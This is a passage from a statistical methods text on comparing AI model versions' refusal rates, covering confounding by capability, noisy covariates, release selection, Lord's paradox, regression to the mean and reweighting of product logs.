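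Cinelli and colleagues describe a well-known case of this in medicine. Babies of smokers have a higher death rate than other babies, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. Smoking is one cause of low birth weight, and others, such as birth defects and malnutrition, can be more dangerous. A low-weight baby whose mother doesn't smoke is more likely to have been affected by one of those other causes. Comparing babies of equal weight can therefore make smoking look protective when it isn't.

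The hidden cause doesn't change the total effect of swapping versions. An evaluator can measure the four-point difference by sending both versions the same requests, even if she knows nothing about their training data. She needs to know about shared causes of capability and refusal only if she wants to work out how much of the difference is due to capability.

### Error in the capability measure

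A composite of benchmarks measures capability imperfectly. Its reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in capability between models. A reliability of 1 means no measurement error, and 0.7 means 30% of the variation is noise.

Random noise in measured capability flattens the estimated slope. Suppose an evaluator estimates the slope from models of the same generation, where the composite has a reliability of 0.7. A true slope of 0.5 will appear as 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. The adjustment then removes 0.35 × 20 = 7 points instead of 10, and the estimated direct effect is 4 − 7 = −3 when the true one is −6. This calculation assumes that the 20-point gap between the two versions is accurate, for example because the evaluator averaged many tests of each. If the true gap were 25 points, the true direct effect would be −8.5.

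A measure's reliability depends on the group of models it is applied to. Suppose the composite's error has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. If true capability in the group has a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100/(100 + 42), or about 0.7. In a group of similar flagship models with a standard deviation of 5 points, it falls to 25/(25 + 42), or about 0.37. The estimated slope would then be about 0.19, and the adjusted difference would be slightly above zero. An evaluator who chose models close to the two versions could therefore get the wrong sign.

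Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how adjusting for a noisy measure can produce a convincing false result. They simulated 120 days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removed the correlation between sales and deaths. Adjusting for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced the correlation only from 0.49 to 0.33. Of 10,000 repetitions, 92% still showed a statistically significant link after this second adjustment.

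Measuring capability with error biases the adjusted estimate, and more data makes the problem worse because the estimate becomes more precise without getting closer to the truth. Suppose capability explains all of a ten-point rise in refusal between two generations of models. If the capability measure has a reliability of 0.7, adjustment removes only seven points and leaves a false direct effect of three points. That effect might not be statistically significant in a comparison of ten models per generation, but it almost certainly would be with thousands.

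When only the covariate has error, a more reliable measure of it always leaves less of the false association. Version comparisons fit this case because each model's version is known. In the running example, raising reliability from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 moves the estimate from −1 to −3 to −5, closer to −6. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common at moderate reliability, but Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, traced this to an assumption that the covariate and the variable of interest are equally unreliable. The finding is therefore no reason to prefer a very poor measure to a mediocre one when comparing versions.

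An evaluator who knows the reliability can correct for random noise by dividing the observed slope by it, which turns 0.35 back into 0.5. No such correction exists for abilities that the composite leaves out. Wang and colleagues point out that MMLU and GPQA measure static knowledge, not tool use or planning. If a new version improved mainly at using tools, a composite of the two benchmarks would understate its gain in capability, however reliably it measured knowledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone adjusting for a composite also say what it omits.

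### When companies release only some models

Outsiders usually borrow slopes from released models, and release decisions can create or distort the relationship between capability and refusal:

capability → release ← refusal

In the earlier example of 400 candidate models, companies released every model except those low on both traits, which made two unrelated traits look opposed. The size of the distortion depends on *q*, the share of candidates with high refusal. Among released models,

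P(high refusal | low capability) = 1  
P(high refusal | high capability) = q.

If *q* is 0.5, as in that example, the shares are 100% and 50%. If *q* is 0.9, they are 100% and 90%, so the distortion is smaller when most candidates are safe.

This can considerably change the adjustment in the running example. Suppose high capability is a score of 70 and low capability is 50, while high refusal is 75% and low refusal is 65%. If *q* is 0.5, released models with low capability have an average refusal rate of 75%, and those with high capability have an average of 70%. The slope is −5/20 = −0.25, even though capability has no effect on refusal. An evaluator who adjusted with this slope would report a difference of 4 + 5 = +9, when the correct figure is +4.

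The false negative slope arises because the release rule lets strength in one trait make up for weakness in the other. If companies instead required high refusal and ignored capability, capability and refusal would remain unrelated among released models. If they required both traits, every released model would have both, and there would be no slope to estimate.

A safety requirement alone can still distort estimates of a training method's effect. Suppose half of candidate models refuse 80% of harmful requests and half refuse 60%, and a new method raises the share of 80% models to three quarters. The method then raises the average refusal rate by five points. If companies release all of the 80% models but only half of the 60% ones, the averages among released models are 77.1% with the method and 73.3% without it, a difference of 3.8 points. Cinelli and colleagues note that such selection biases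 the size of an existing effect but doesn't create one. If the method did nothing, both groups would have the same average before and after selection.

In one arrangement, adjusting for capability repairs selection bias, even though capability is a result of training:

training method → capability → release ← developer caution → refusal

If cautious developers release fewer models and also train them to refuse more, then analyzing only released models makes the training method correlated with caution, and therefore with refusal. Comparing models of equal capability removes this correlation, but the comparison works only if capability itself doesn't affect refusal, which is doubtful for requests that disguise their purpose. A developer can avoid the problem by including its unreleased candidates in the analysis.

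### The case for each figure

The main reason to publish adjusted figures is to identify what Ren and colleagues call "differential safety progress", meaning technical improvements that benefit a system's safety more than its other properties. A correct adjustment can expose safetywashing, because a rise in refusal that came only from greater capability would disappear from the adjusted figures. Ren and colleagues contrast AI with computer security, where people can usually tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as entangled as capability and safety are in AI, companies could present speed improvements as security research.

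Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. They also point out that a benchmark is most open to misuse when both its correlation and its slope are high. The slope is more useful for comparing two versions, because a correlation of 0.9 could go with a slope of only 0.01. A 20-point gain in capability would then explain only a 0.2-point change in refusal.

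Adjusted figures can also help a developer plan. Suppose it wants to build a cheaper model with a capability of 50, using the new version's safety training. If the slope is 0.5 and causal, that model would refuse about 59% of harmful requests, six percentage points less than the old version. The developer could not predict this drop from the unadjusted rise from 65% to 69%.

The argument for unadjusted figures is that they describe the model people will use. Out of 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test, the new version would refuse 400 more than the old one, and the reason doesn't matter to anyone those requests would have harmed. Comparing unadjusted figures also doesn't require estimating a slope from other models. Nobody can deploy a copy of the new version with the old version's capability, so the refusal rate predicted for such a copy has little bearing on whether to release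 the real one.

Adjusting for capability can be dangerous when capability makes the outcome worse. In the earlier example, completed harm rose from 10% to 16% of requests although the new version made half as many attempts. At the old version's success rate, the new version would have completed harm on only 5% of requests. Evaluators could therefore truthfully report that harm halved at equal ability, but a company that relied on this adjusted result would release a model that does 60% more harm on the same requests.

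Release decisions should therefore be based on unadjusted outcomes. A developer who wants to know whether safety training worked would do better to train a version without it than to adjust for capability. Outsiders can't do that, so an adjusted figure may be the best evidence they have, but a single number such as −6 doesn't show how much the result depends on the borrowed slope. An evaluator could instead publish the four-point rise in refusal, the 20-point rise in capability and the break-even slope of 0.2, then explain which slopes she considers plausible and why. A reader who thinks the true slope is 0.1 can then calculate a direct effect of +2.

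## Comparing versions that start from different scores

Evaluators comparing versions adjust for the baseline score, which is the older version's score on the safety outcome, as well as for capability. The baseline score matters when they compare several model lines, each a series of versions of one product, to see which line's update improved safety more. Statisticians have argued since the 1960s about how to allow for different starting scores in such comparisons.

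### The choice of scale

Suppose two companies update their models, and each tests its old and new versions on the same harmful requests:

| | Line A | Line B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate before | 60% | 90% |
| Refusal rate after | 75% | 96% |
| Gain in percentage points | 15 | 6 |
| Reduction in failures | 37.5% | 60% |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.69 | 0.98 |

A failure here is a harmful request that the model doesn't refuse. The log-odds of a refusal rate *p* are ln(p/(1 − p)). Line A's odds of refusing doubled, from 1.5 to 3, while line B's rose from 9 to 24, a factor of 2.7. Line A improved more in percentage points, but line B improved more on the other two scales.

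The right scale depends on what the comparison is for. If each product receives 10,000 harmful requests like those in the test, line A's update stops 1,500 more of them and line B's stops 600 more. If instead a user keeps rewording a request until the model complies, and each attempt has the same independent chance of success, line A's update raises the average number of attempts from 2.5 to 4, and line B's raises it from 10 to 25. Someone worried about casual misuse could reasonably prefer line A's update, while someone worried about persistent attackers could prefer line B's.

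The starting score also limits how many percentage points a model can gain. Line B could gain at most ten, so even a perfect update would have produced a smaller gain than line A's 15. Log-odds have no upper limit, but near 100% a few requests can change them a lot. A model that goes from 996 refusals in 1,000 to 998 has doubled its odds of refusing, just as line A did with 150 more refusals. At exactly 100%, the log-odds are infinite.

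The difficulty of the test can favour one line too. Xiao, Higgins and Kasim (2017), in *An Empirical Unravelling of Lord's Paradox*, describe the problem in schools: an easy test can wrongly suggest that weaker pupils made more progress, and a hard test can wrongly suggest that stronger pupils did. The logistic model from item response theory shows why. In its simplest form, a model at θ refuses a request of difficulty *b* with probability σ(θ − b). Suppose a weaker line starts at θ = 0, a stronger one starts at θ = 2, and both improve by exactly 1:

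| | Weaker line | Stronger line |
|---|---|---|
| Easy test (b = −1) | 73% → 88% | 95% → 98% |
| Hard test (b = 3) | 5% → 12% | 27% → 50% |

The weaker line gains five times as many points as the stronger line on the easy test, and the stronger line gains three times as many as the weaker on the hard one. Both lines gain 1 in log-odds on each test, but only because the example assumes they do. If an update instead fixed the same number of failures in each line, the two would tie in percentage points.

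### Lord's paradox

Once evaluators have chosen a scale, they must still decide how to allow for different starting scores. *A Paradox in the Interpretation of Group Comparisons* (Lord, 1967) uses the example of a university that weighs its students in September and again in June to study the effects of the food in its dining halls. Individual students gain or lose weight, but the average weight of each sex stays the same. Two statisticians make correct calculations from these data but reach different conclusions. One looks at the changes in weight and finds no effect on either sex. The other uses analysis of covariance to compare men and women who had the same weight in September, and finds that the men gained more.

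The same thing can happen with refusal rates. Suppose researchers collect many model lines and compare those that received extra safety training with those that did not:

| | Average before update | Average after update |
|---|---|---|
| Lines without extra training | 40% | 40% |
| Lines with extra training | 80% | 80% |

Within each group, a line that starts one point above another ends half a point above it on average, so the slope of new score on baseline score is 0.5. Comparing change scores gives

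(80 − 80) − (40 − 40) = 0,

which suggests that the extra training did nothing. The baseline-adjusted comparison gives

(80 − 40) − 0.5 × (80 − 40) = 20,

which suggests that it added 20 points.

Lines that start at 60% show where the 20 points come from. In the group without extra training, such a line starts 20 points above its group's average and loses half of that lead, so it ends at 50% on average. In the group with extra training, it starts 20 points below its group's average and makes up half of that gap, so it ends at 70% on average. Lines in each group move towards their group's average, which stays the same because the rises and falls cancel.

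Holland and Rubin, in *On Lord's Paradox ANCOVA*, argue that Lord's two statisticians both describe the data correctly and seem to disagree only because they describe different aspects of it. A causal claim also needs an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Here, that means assuming what average score the lines with extra training would have reached without it. Comparing change scores puts this average at 80%, because the other group's average didn't change. Adjusting for the baseline puts it at 60%, because the regression for the other group predicts that final score for a line that starts at 80%.

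### Diagrams that support each answer

Suppose developers decide whether to add the extra training by looking at the old version's score. For example, companies whose models already refuse a lot might sell to schools, which demand still more safety training. The diagram is then:

baseline score → extra training  
baseline score → new score  
extra training → new score

The baseline score is a confounder, and adjusting for it gives the right answer, 20 points. Lines that started at 80% stayed there with the extra training, but would have fallen to 60% on average without it. The adjustment requires both groups to include lines with similar baseline scores. If every line without extra training had scored below 55% before its update, the 60% figure would be an extrapolation from lines with lower baseline scores.

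In a different case, a lasting trait of the developer, such as its caution, affects everything:

developer caution → extra training  
developer caution → baseline score  
developer caution → new score

Suppose caution adds the same number of points to both scores, and the rest of each score is temporary, such as luck in a particular training run. The cautious developers' lines were 40 points ahead before the extra training and would have stayed 40 points ahead without it. In this case, the change scores correctly show that the training had no effect. Adjusting for the baseline score removes only half of the 40-point gap, because that score is a noisy measure of caution. Adjusting for an imperfect measure of capability causes the same error.

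The extra training might also belong to a safety programme that began before the old version and shaped both versions:

safety programme → baseline score → new score  
safety programme → new score

Here the baseline score is a mediator, because the programme came before the old version. Pearl (2016), in *Lord’s Paradox Revisited*, reads Lord's story in this way, with a student's sex affecting June weight both directly and through September weight. If *a* is the programme's effect on the baseline score, *c* is the effect of one baseline point on the new score, and *b* is the programme's direct effect on the new score, then

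total effect on the change = b + ac − a = 20 + 0.5 × 40 − 40 = 0  
direct effect on the new score = b = 20.

Pearl concludes that both of Lord's statisticians were right, one about a total effect and the other about a direct effect. His conclusion assumes that nothing else affects both scores. In the example, neither figure is the programme's total effect on the new version's refusal rate, which is b + ac, or 40 points. An evaluator who relied on the change scores would report "no effect" even though the programme doubled the refusal rate of both versions.

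### The case against change scores

In *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023) reject the view that the two methods merely answer different questions. They argue that anyone asking what causes change wants to know about the part that a cause could influence, which they call exogenous change. This excludes random change and change that follows automatically from the starting value, as when a line that scored unusually high drifts back down.

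In a linear model without random error, exogenous change is C = Y₁ − βY₀, where Y₀ is the baseline score, Y₁ is the new score and β is the slope. The change score is then

Y₁ − Y₀ = C − (1 − β)Y₀.

The last term subtracts more from lines that started high. In the example, C averages 20 for the lines without extra training and 40 for those with it. The change score subtracts a further 20 from the first group and 40 from the second, so both end at zero. If developers had assigned the training at random, both groups would have started with about the same average score, and the subtraction would have cancelled out in the comparison.

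Tennant and colleagues tested both methods on simulated students whose average weights differed by 12 kg between the sexes at both times. The simulation included a 6 kg direct effect of sex on later weight, which change scores estimated as zero. Adjusting for baseline weight gave 6.0 kg when September weight was measured perfectly, 7.8 kg when it was measured with error, and 7.0 kg when two error-prone measurements were averaged. The researchers then added physical activity, which sex affected and which in turn affected weight at both times. With this addition, ordinary baseline adjustment gave only 2.4 kg, even with perfect measurement.

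The simulation shows that change scores can fail badly when the baseline is a mediator, and that adjustment can fail too. It doesn't show how often real data look like this, because the researchers chose the diagram. They also chose to estimate the direct effect. If sex had influenced June weight only through a lasting difference between the groups, zero would have been the right answer for an evaluator interested in new influences during the year.

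Economists and other social scientists often defend change scores under another name, difference-in-differences, which means subtracting the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group. The method relies on parallel trends:

E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | treated] = E[Y₁(0) − Y₀(0) | untreated],

where Y(0) is the score without the treatment. In words, the two groups would have changed by the same average amount if neither had received it. They can start at very different levels, because a constant difference disappears in the subtraction. A further condition, no anticipation, requires that the treatment did not already affect the baseline score. A safety programme that shaped the old version breaks this condition.

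Tennant and colleagues accept that change scores work when both conditions hold, but they expect this to be rare outside natural experiments. With AI models, whether the conditions hold depends on how developers choose their safety training. If developers react to the old version's test results, the parallel trends assumption will probably fail. If a company's strictness comes from a stable policy, a lasting gap between its models and other companies' models is plausible, and an evaluator who adjusts for baseline scores may mistake that gap for an effect of the latest update. Testing the old version many times can reduce noise in its measured score, but it won't remove the random variation from the training run that produced that version.

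Researchers disagree about which method Lord was warning about. Tennant and colleagues describe his article as a warning about change scores. Shiffrin, in *The Chasm between Scientific and Statistical Inference Demonstrated by Lord's Paradox*, says Lord wanted to show the absurdity of using analysis of covariance without good reason. Lord's conclusion supports neither method, since he thought no statistical procedure could be relied on to correct for uncontrolled preexisting differences.

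### Bounds from using both methods

Parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another, as Ding and Li (2019), in *A bracketing relationship between difference-in-differences and lagged-dependent-variable adjustment*, point out. This matters a great deal for refusal rates. Suppose line B received extra safety training in its update and line A did not, so line A's change stands for what would have happened to line B:

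| Scale on which trends are parallel | Line B without the training | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 105% | −9 points |
| Proportional change in failures | 93.75% | +2.25 points |
| Log-odds | 94.7% | +1.3 points |

The assumption cannot hold in percentage points here, because it would require a model to refuse 105% of requests. An evaluator who subtracted one gain from the other (6 − 15 = −9) would still be relying on it, and might conclude that the training did harm.

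Baseline adjustment relies on a different assumption, called ignorability, which is exchangeability among lines with the same baseline score:

Y₁(0) ⫫ G | Y₀,

where G is the group a line belongs to. This assumption doesn't depend on the scale, although a straight-line regression used to apply it does.

Ding and Li prove that, under two conditions, researchers can predict whether difference-in-differences or baseline adjustment will give the higher estimate. The slope of new score on baseline score must be below 1 in the untreated group, and one group's baseline scores must be lower than the other's across the whole distribution, not just on average. Difference-in-differences then gives the higher estimate if the treated group started lower, and baseline adjustment does if it started higher. Both conditions can be checked in the data.

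In the refusal example, the slope is 0.5 and the treated lines started higher, so by the theorem the change-score estimate of 0 is below the adjusted estimate of 20, provided that the treated lines' starting scores are higher across the whole distribution. If developers had instead given the training to their weakest lines, with treated lines averaging 40% at both times and untreated lines averaging 80%, the change-score estimate would still be 0. The adjusted estimate would be −40 + 0.5 × 40 = −20, so the training would look harmful even though neither group's average changed.

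The two estimates bound the true effect if either parallel trends or ignorability holds. If neither does, the effect can lie outside that range. For instance, if commercial pressure would have pulled the treated lines down to 50% without the extra training, the training's effect was 30 points. Ding and Li recommend reporting both estimates, preferably with an analysis of how violations of the assumptions would change them. In the refusal example, a report would give a range of 0 to 20 points and explain what would have to be true for the effect to fall outside it.

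The range can be wide or negligible in practice. Ding and Li reanalysed a study of a minimum wage increase in New Jersey, whose fast-food restaurants started with fewer employees than those in Pennsylvania. Difference-in-differences estimated that the increase added 2.4 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant, while two forms of baseline adjustment gave 0.3 and 0.9. In a study of flood aid and German elections, the slope was very close to 1, and every method estimated the governing party's gain at about 7.1 or 7.2 percentage points.

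A small difference in starting scores also keeps the range narrow. Xiao and colleagues reanalysed 50 outcomes from 34 education projects, most of them randomised trials, and found that the methods diverged when the groups' starting scores differed substantially. In eight of the 50 comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations before the intervention. Random assignment makes large imbalances unlikely but can't rule them out, especially when an evaluator is comparing a handful of model lines, far fewer units than a school trial has pupils.

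### Prompts chosen because the old version failed

The drift towards the average in Lord's example is called regression to the mean. It also affects individual prompts and can make an unchanged model look improved.

Suppose a developer runs the old version once on 1,000 harmful requests. The model always refuses 600 of them, always answers 300, and refuses each of the remaining 100 half the time. It will fail on about 350 requests, and the developer saves these as a test for the next version. The old version's score on this new test is 0% by construction. But if the developer runs the *same* model on the 350 requests again, it will refuse about 25 of them, or 7%. In general, if the model refuses request *i* with probability pᵢ, its expected score when retested on its failures is

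Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

The spurious gain is larger when the model's replies are more random. If the model had a 65% chance of refusing each of the 1,000 requests, its score on the saved failures would rise from 0% to 65%.

Running the old version again on the saved requests, and using the fresh score as its baseline, removes this error. But the requests would still be a biased sample for comparing versions. In the running example, the new version alone refuses nine requests in 100 and the old version alone refuses five. Even if every reply were perfectly repeatable, the choice of requests would determine the result:

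| Requests chosen | Old version refuses | New version refuses |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 65% | 69% |
| The 35 that the old version answered | 0% | 26% |
| The 31 that the new version answered | 16% | 0% |

A test made from the old version's failures shows a 26-point gain, although the gain on all the requests is four points. A test made from the new version's failures would make the old version look safer. Saved failures can show how many known problems an update fixed, but to compare the versions, the evaluator also needs requests chosen without looking at either version's answers.

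### Cacioli's item-level study

In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tracked how accuracy on individual questions changed between model versions. An evaluator could apply the same method to refusals. The study compared Meta's Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 (both 8 billion parameters), and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) with Qwen 3 (8 billion). It used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU knowledge test, divided equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question ten times.

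To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology, where therapists use it to judge whether a patient has improved. For each question,

RCI = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / S,

where S is the standard error of the difference, estimated from how consistent each model's repeated answers were. A value beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change. Most of the 2,000 questions showed none, 79% for Llama and 72% for Qwen. Cacioli then set aside the questions on which accuracy was exactly 0% or 100% in both versions:

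| | Llama 3 → 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 → 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 37.0% → 38.6% | 44.9% → 47.7% |
| Questions left after exclusions | 952 | 652 |
| Started at 0–20%: reliable changes | 163 of 454, all upwards | 83% of 273, all upwards |
| Started at 80–100%: reliable changes | 105 of 187, all downwards | 81% of 218, mostly downwards |

Scores rose on questions that started low and fell on questions that started high. As Cacioli says, regression to the mean would produce this pattern.

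Random variation in the replies can explain only a small part of these changes. Among the Qwen questions that changed reliably, the median change was 90 percentage points. Random variation is greatest when a model answers a question correctly half the time, and even then two sets of ten answers would differ by 90 points or more only about once in 25,000 comparisons. The median for Llama was 50 points across 426 changed questions, so at least 213 changed by 50 points or more. If both versions had a 50% chance of answering each of the 2,000 questions correctly, only about 83 questions would have changed that much by chance. Testing the same version twice would therefore not produce most of the large changes.

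The exclusion rule, however, largely determined the *direction* of the changes. It removed questions that stayed at 0% or stayed at 100%, so every remaining question that started at 0% must have risen, and every one that started at 100% must have fallen. Llama 3 got 906 questions always wrong and 524 always right, 1,430 in all, and the rule excluded 1,048 of them. The remaining 382, or 40% of the questions analysed, could only move towards the middle. For Qwen the figure is 368, or 56%. Most of the other questions in the lowest and highest groups had little room to move away from the middle. The same pattern would appear if two versions had equal overall accuracy but different strengths, or if the old and new versions were swapped, as in the example of saved failures.

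Cacioli also compared the number of changes with what chance would produce, by shuffling the version labels. For Qwen, the 306 improvements just exceeded the 95% threshold of 299, while the 254 deteriorations did not. These figures fit a procedure that randomly swaps the two versions' results on each question. Among 560 changed questions, such swaps would produce more than about 299 improvements only 5% of the time. That procedure tests whether improvements outnumber deteriorations, but it can't show whether more questions changed than noise would produce. The Llama result is harder to accept because the paper's counts conflict. It reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591 changed questions, and says both counts exceeded a threshold of 229. But that threshold fits the total of 426 changed questions given elsewhere in the paper.

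Cacioli argues that regression to the mean can't fully explain the changes, because they differ by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at the other three subjects, while Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. Cacioli reasons that regression alone should produce the same pattern in both families, because it doesn't depend on subject. But it does depend on starting accuracy, which can differ by subject and by model. If Llama 3 started with high scores on more of the analysed questions in physics than in other subjects, its physics accuracy would have had further to fall. Comparing subjects among questions with the same starting accuracy would show whether Llama 3.1 really got worse at physics.

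## Comparing versions on real user requests

Unlike in a test, the version that answered a request in a product's logs often depended on the request or its sender. Paying customers may get the newest version, some people pick a version by hand, and companies send certain requests to a different model based on the content.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a rule that sends a request from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, when a classifier (a smaller automated system) detects a restricted biology task. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, some higher-risk requests to Opus 5 also go to a less capable model or get no answer.

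Routing like this can make identical models look different. Suppose a main model and its fallback each refuse 80% of dangerous requests and 1% of others. Users send the main model 10,000 requests, 200 of them dangerous, and a classifier passes 180 of the dangerous ones to the fallback. The fallback also gets 1,000 ordinary requests of its own. In the logs, the main model refuses 1.2% of its requests and the fallback refuses 13%.

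### When the mix of requests changes

Even without a router, the mix of requests can change between releases:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 90% | 95% |
| Refusal rate on borderline requests | 10% | 15% |
| Harmful share of requests | 50% | 20% |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 31% |

The new version refuses more of both kinds of request, yet its overall refusal rate is 19 points lower. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds within every group reverses when someone combines the groups. The overall rate is an average weighted by the mix:

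old version: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%  
new version: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 15% = 31%.

Standardisation removes the reversal by applying the same mix of requests to both versions. With the old mix, the new version would refuse 55% of requests, against the old version's 50%. With the new mix, the figures are 31% and 26%. The difference is five points under either mix because the new version's refusal rate is five points higher on each kind of request.

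The choice of mix matters more when the new version refuses more of one kind of request and less of the other. If it refused 98% of harmful requests and 5% of borderline ones, its overall refusal rate would be 1.5 points higher than the old version's on the old mix and 2.4 points lower on the new mix. In that case, an analyst should use the mix she expects in future or report the two kinds separately. Separate figures are also easier to interpret, since a rise in refusals of harmful requests is usually welcome, while a rise in refusals of borderline ones may be over-refusal.

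### When the new version changes what people ask

Standardisation is the right correction if the mix changed for some reason unrelated to the release, such as a news event or a school holiday:

calendar time → version → refusal  
calendar time → kind of request → refusal

But people with harmful aims might also stop asking because the new version keeps refusing them. The mix is then a mediator:

version → kind of request → refusal  
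version → refusal

If the release caused the whole change in the mix, the raw fall of 19 points is its total effect on the overall refusal rate, and the standardised rise of five points is its direct effect with the mix held fixed. The release may also have caused only part of the change. Suppose the harmful share would have fallen to 35% without the release. The old version would then have refused 38% of requests, so the release lowered the rate by seven points.

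Out of 10,000 requests to each version, the number of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse falls from 500 to 100. These figures don't measure harm, and some of the fall may have occurred because people took their requests to another company's model.

A new version can change requests within minutes. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, randomly assigned people to OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and asked them to reproduce a target image in at least ten attempts. People with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and their images were more similar to the target. The researchers then ran the prompts through both versions. These are the gains in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts:

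| | On DALL-E 2 | On DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | 0.0020 | 0.0164 |

Jahani and colleagues attribute about half of the gain to the model and half to the changed prompts, but this split assumes that the model changes first. If the prompts change first, they account for only 12% of the gain (0.0020 of 0.0164), because DALL-E 2 could make little use of the longer prompts. Either way, a test that reused the old prompts would have found only about half of the improvement that users got.

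The experiment measured image quality, not safety, but people seeking harmful answers can adapt too. If a test consists of jailbreaks that people wrote for the old version, the new version may look safer on the test than it is in use.

### What each remedy assumes

If the mix is a confounder, the simplest remedy is to stratify by comparing refusal rates within each kind of request, then averaging them over a common mix. This assumes that, within each kind, nothing else that affects refusal also influenced which version got the request. That assumption can fail for a category as broad as "harmful". If the most blatant harmful requests went to the new version, its 95% refusal rate would partly reflect requests that are easier to recognise. Both versions must also have received some requests of every kind. If a classifier diverts every dangerous biology request away from the main model, the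 logs contain no evidence of how that model would have answered them.

Weighting gets the same result by counting some requests more than others. To match the old mix, each harmful request to the new version counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times and each borderline one counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times. Among 10,000 requests, the 1,900 refusals of harmful requests count as 4,750 and the 1,200 refusals of borderline ones count as 750. The total is 5,500, a weighted refusal rate of 55%.

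Weighting is more practical when requests differ in too many ways to sort into a few kinds. The analyst estimates each request's propensity, the probability that a request with its features would go to a given version, and uses it to calculate the request's weight. Weighting requires the same assumptions as stratifying, and large weights make the result imprecise. If only 100 of the new version's 10,000 requests were harmful, each would count 50 times. The weighted log would then give only about as much precision as 400 unweighted requests, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where *w* is a request's weight.

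Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, used a doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with prediction, to train a router from logs. For a request *x* and a version *t*, the estimated outcome is

Ŷ(t) = r̂(x, t) + D × (y − r̂(x, t)) / p̂(t | x).

Here r̂ is the predicted outcome, *y* is the logged outcome, p̂ is the estimated propensity, and D is 1 if the request went to version *t* and 0 otherwise.

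With the mixes above, two logs of 10,000 requests contain 7,000 harmful requests, of which 2,000 went to the new version, so the true propensity for the new version is 0.286. Suppose the new version refuses 95% of harmful requests but the prediction is 80%. The prediction is then 15 points too low on the 2,000 harmful requests in the new version's log. Dividing that error by 0.286 and averaging over all 7,000 requests adds back 15 points, which brings the estimate to the correct 95%. If the prediction is right but the propensity is wrong, the errors average zero and the estimate is still 95%. If both are wrong, with a prediction of 80% and a propensity of 0.5, the estimate is 88.6%.

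The method can't correct for an unrecorded factor that affects both the choice of version and the outcome. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and the logged context is enough. Tsiourvas and colleagues also assume that the version handling one request doesn't affect the outcome of another. This assumption fails if the new version refuses a request and the user then sends it to the old one.

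Randomised assignment avoids the problem of unrecorded factors, because chance decides who gets which version. What it measures depends on whether the company randomises requests or users. Randomising each request gives both versions the same mix of requests, so the comparison shows the effect on the requests people currently send. Randomising users, and keeping each on one version for weeks, gives them time to change what they ask in response to that version. The raw difference between versions then includes the effect of those changes.

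### The Partial Testimony of Logs

Randomised experiments on live products tend to be small, because they are costly and override people's choice of model. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, studied how to combine a small experiment with a large log. Their diagram has five variables:

U → A → M → Y  
U → Y  
X → A, M and Y

X is the request and its context, A is the model or version, M is its reply, and Y is a score for the reply, such as the user's rating. U, the confounder, is anything about the user that the log doesn't record. The diagram has no arrow from U to M, so two people who send the same request in the same context to the same version get replies from the same distribution. It also has no arrow from A to Y, so the version affects the score only through the reply.

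Suppose half of all users like short answers and would rate a short reply 0.9, while the other half would rate it 0.5. Its average over all users would be 0.7. But if 80% of the people who choose a concise version like short answers, the same reply will average 0.82 in that version's log. Comparing identical replies to identical requests doesn't remove this bias, because each version's raters have different preferences, so logs alone are not enough to estimate how a version would score with users in general.

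Jin and Syrgkanis therefore use three sources of data:

- a large log in which users chose the version
- a small experiment that assigns versions at random and collects scores
- a simulator that reruns any version on stored requests.

The experiment gives r(x, m), the average score for reply *m* to request *x* when users didn't choose the version. The simulator gives the replies that each version would produce. The value of version *a* for request *x* is then

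q(x, a) = E[r(x, M)], with M drawn from the simulator's replies by *a* to *x*.

Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator together identify this value. The log isn't needed for identification, but it can make the estimate more precise. The proof assumes that the simulator reproduces the replies users would really get, that the experiment includes replies of the same sort, and that choosing a version doesn't change how a person scores a given reply. Averaging over requests also requires the experiment's requests to represent those the company cares about. The result covers only single replies. In a longer conversation, the user's unrecorded traits influence later messages, and through them later replies.

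Refusal rates are easier to compare. If a grader uses only the request and the reply to decide whether the reply is a refusal, nothing else about the user can affect the outcome. An evaluator can then skip the experiment, run both versions on a sample of logged requests and compare the refusal rates, although people may have written those requests with the old version in mind. She would still need an experiment for outcomes that depend on the person, such as whether a refusal makes someone leave.

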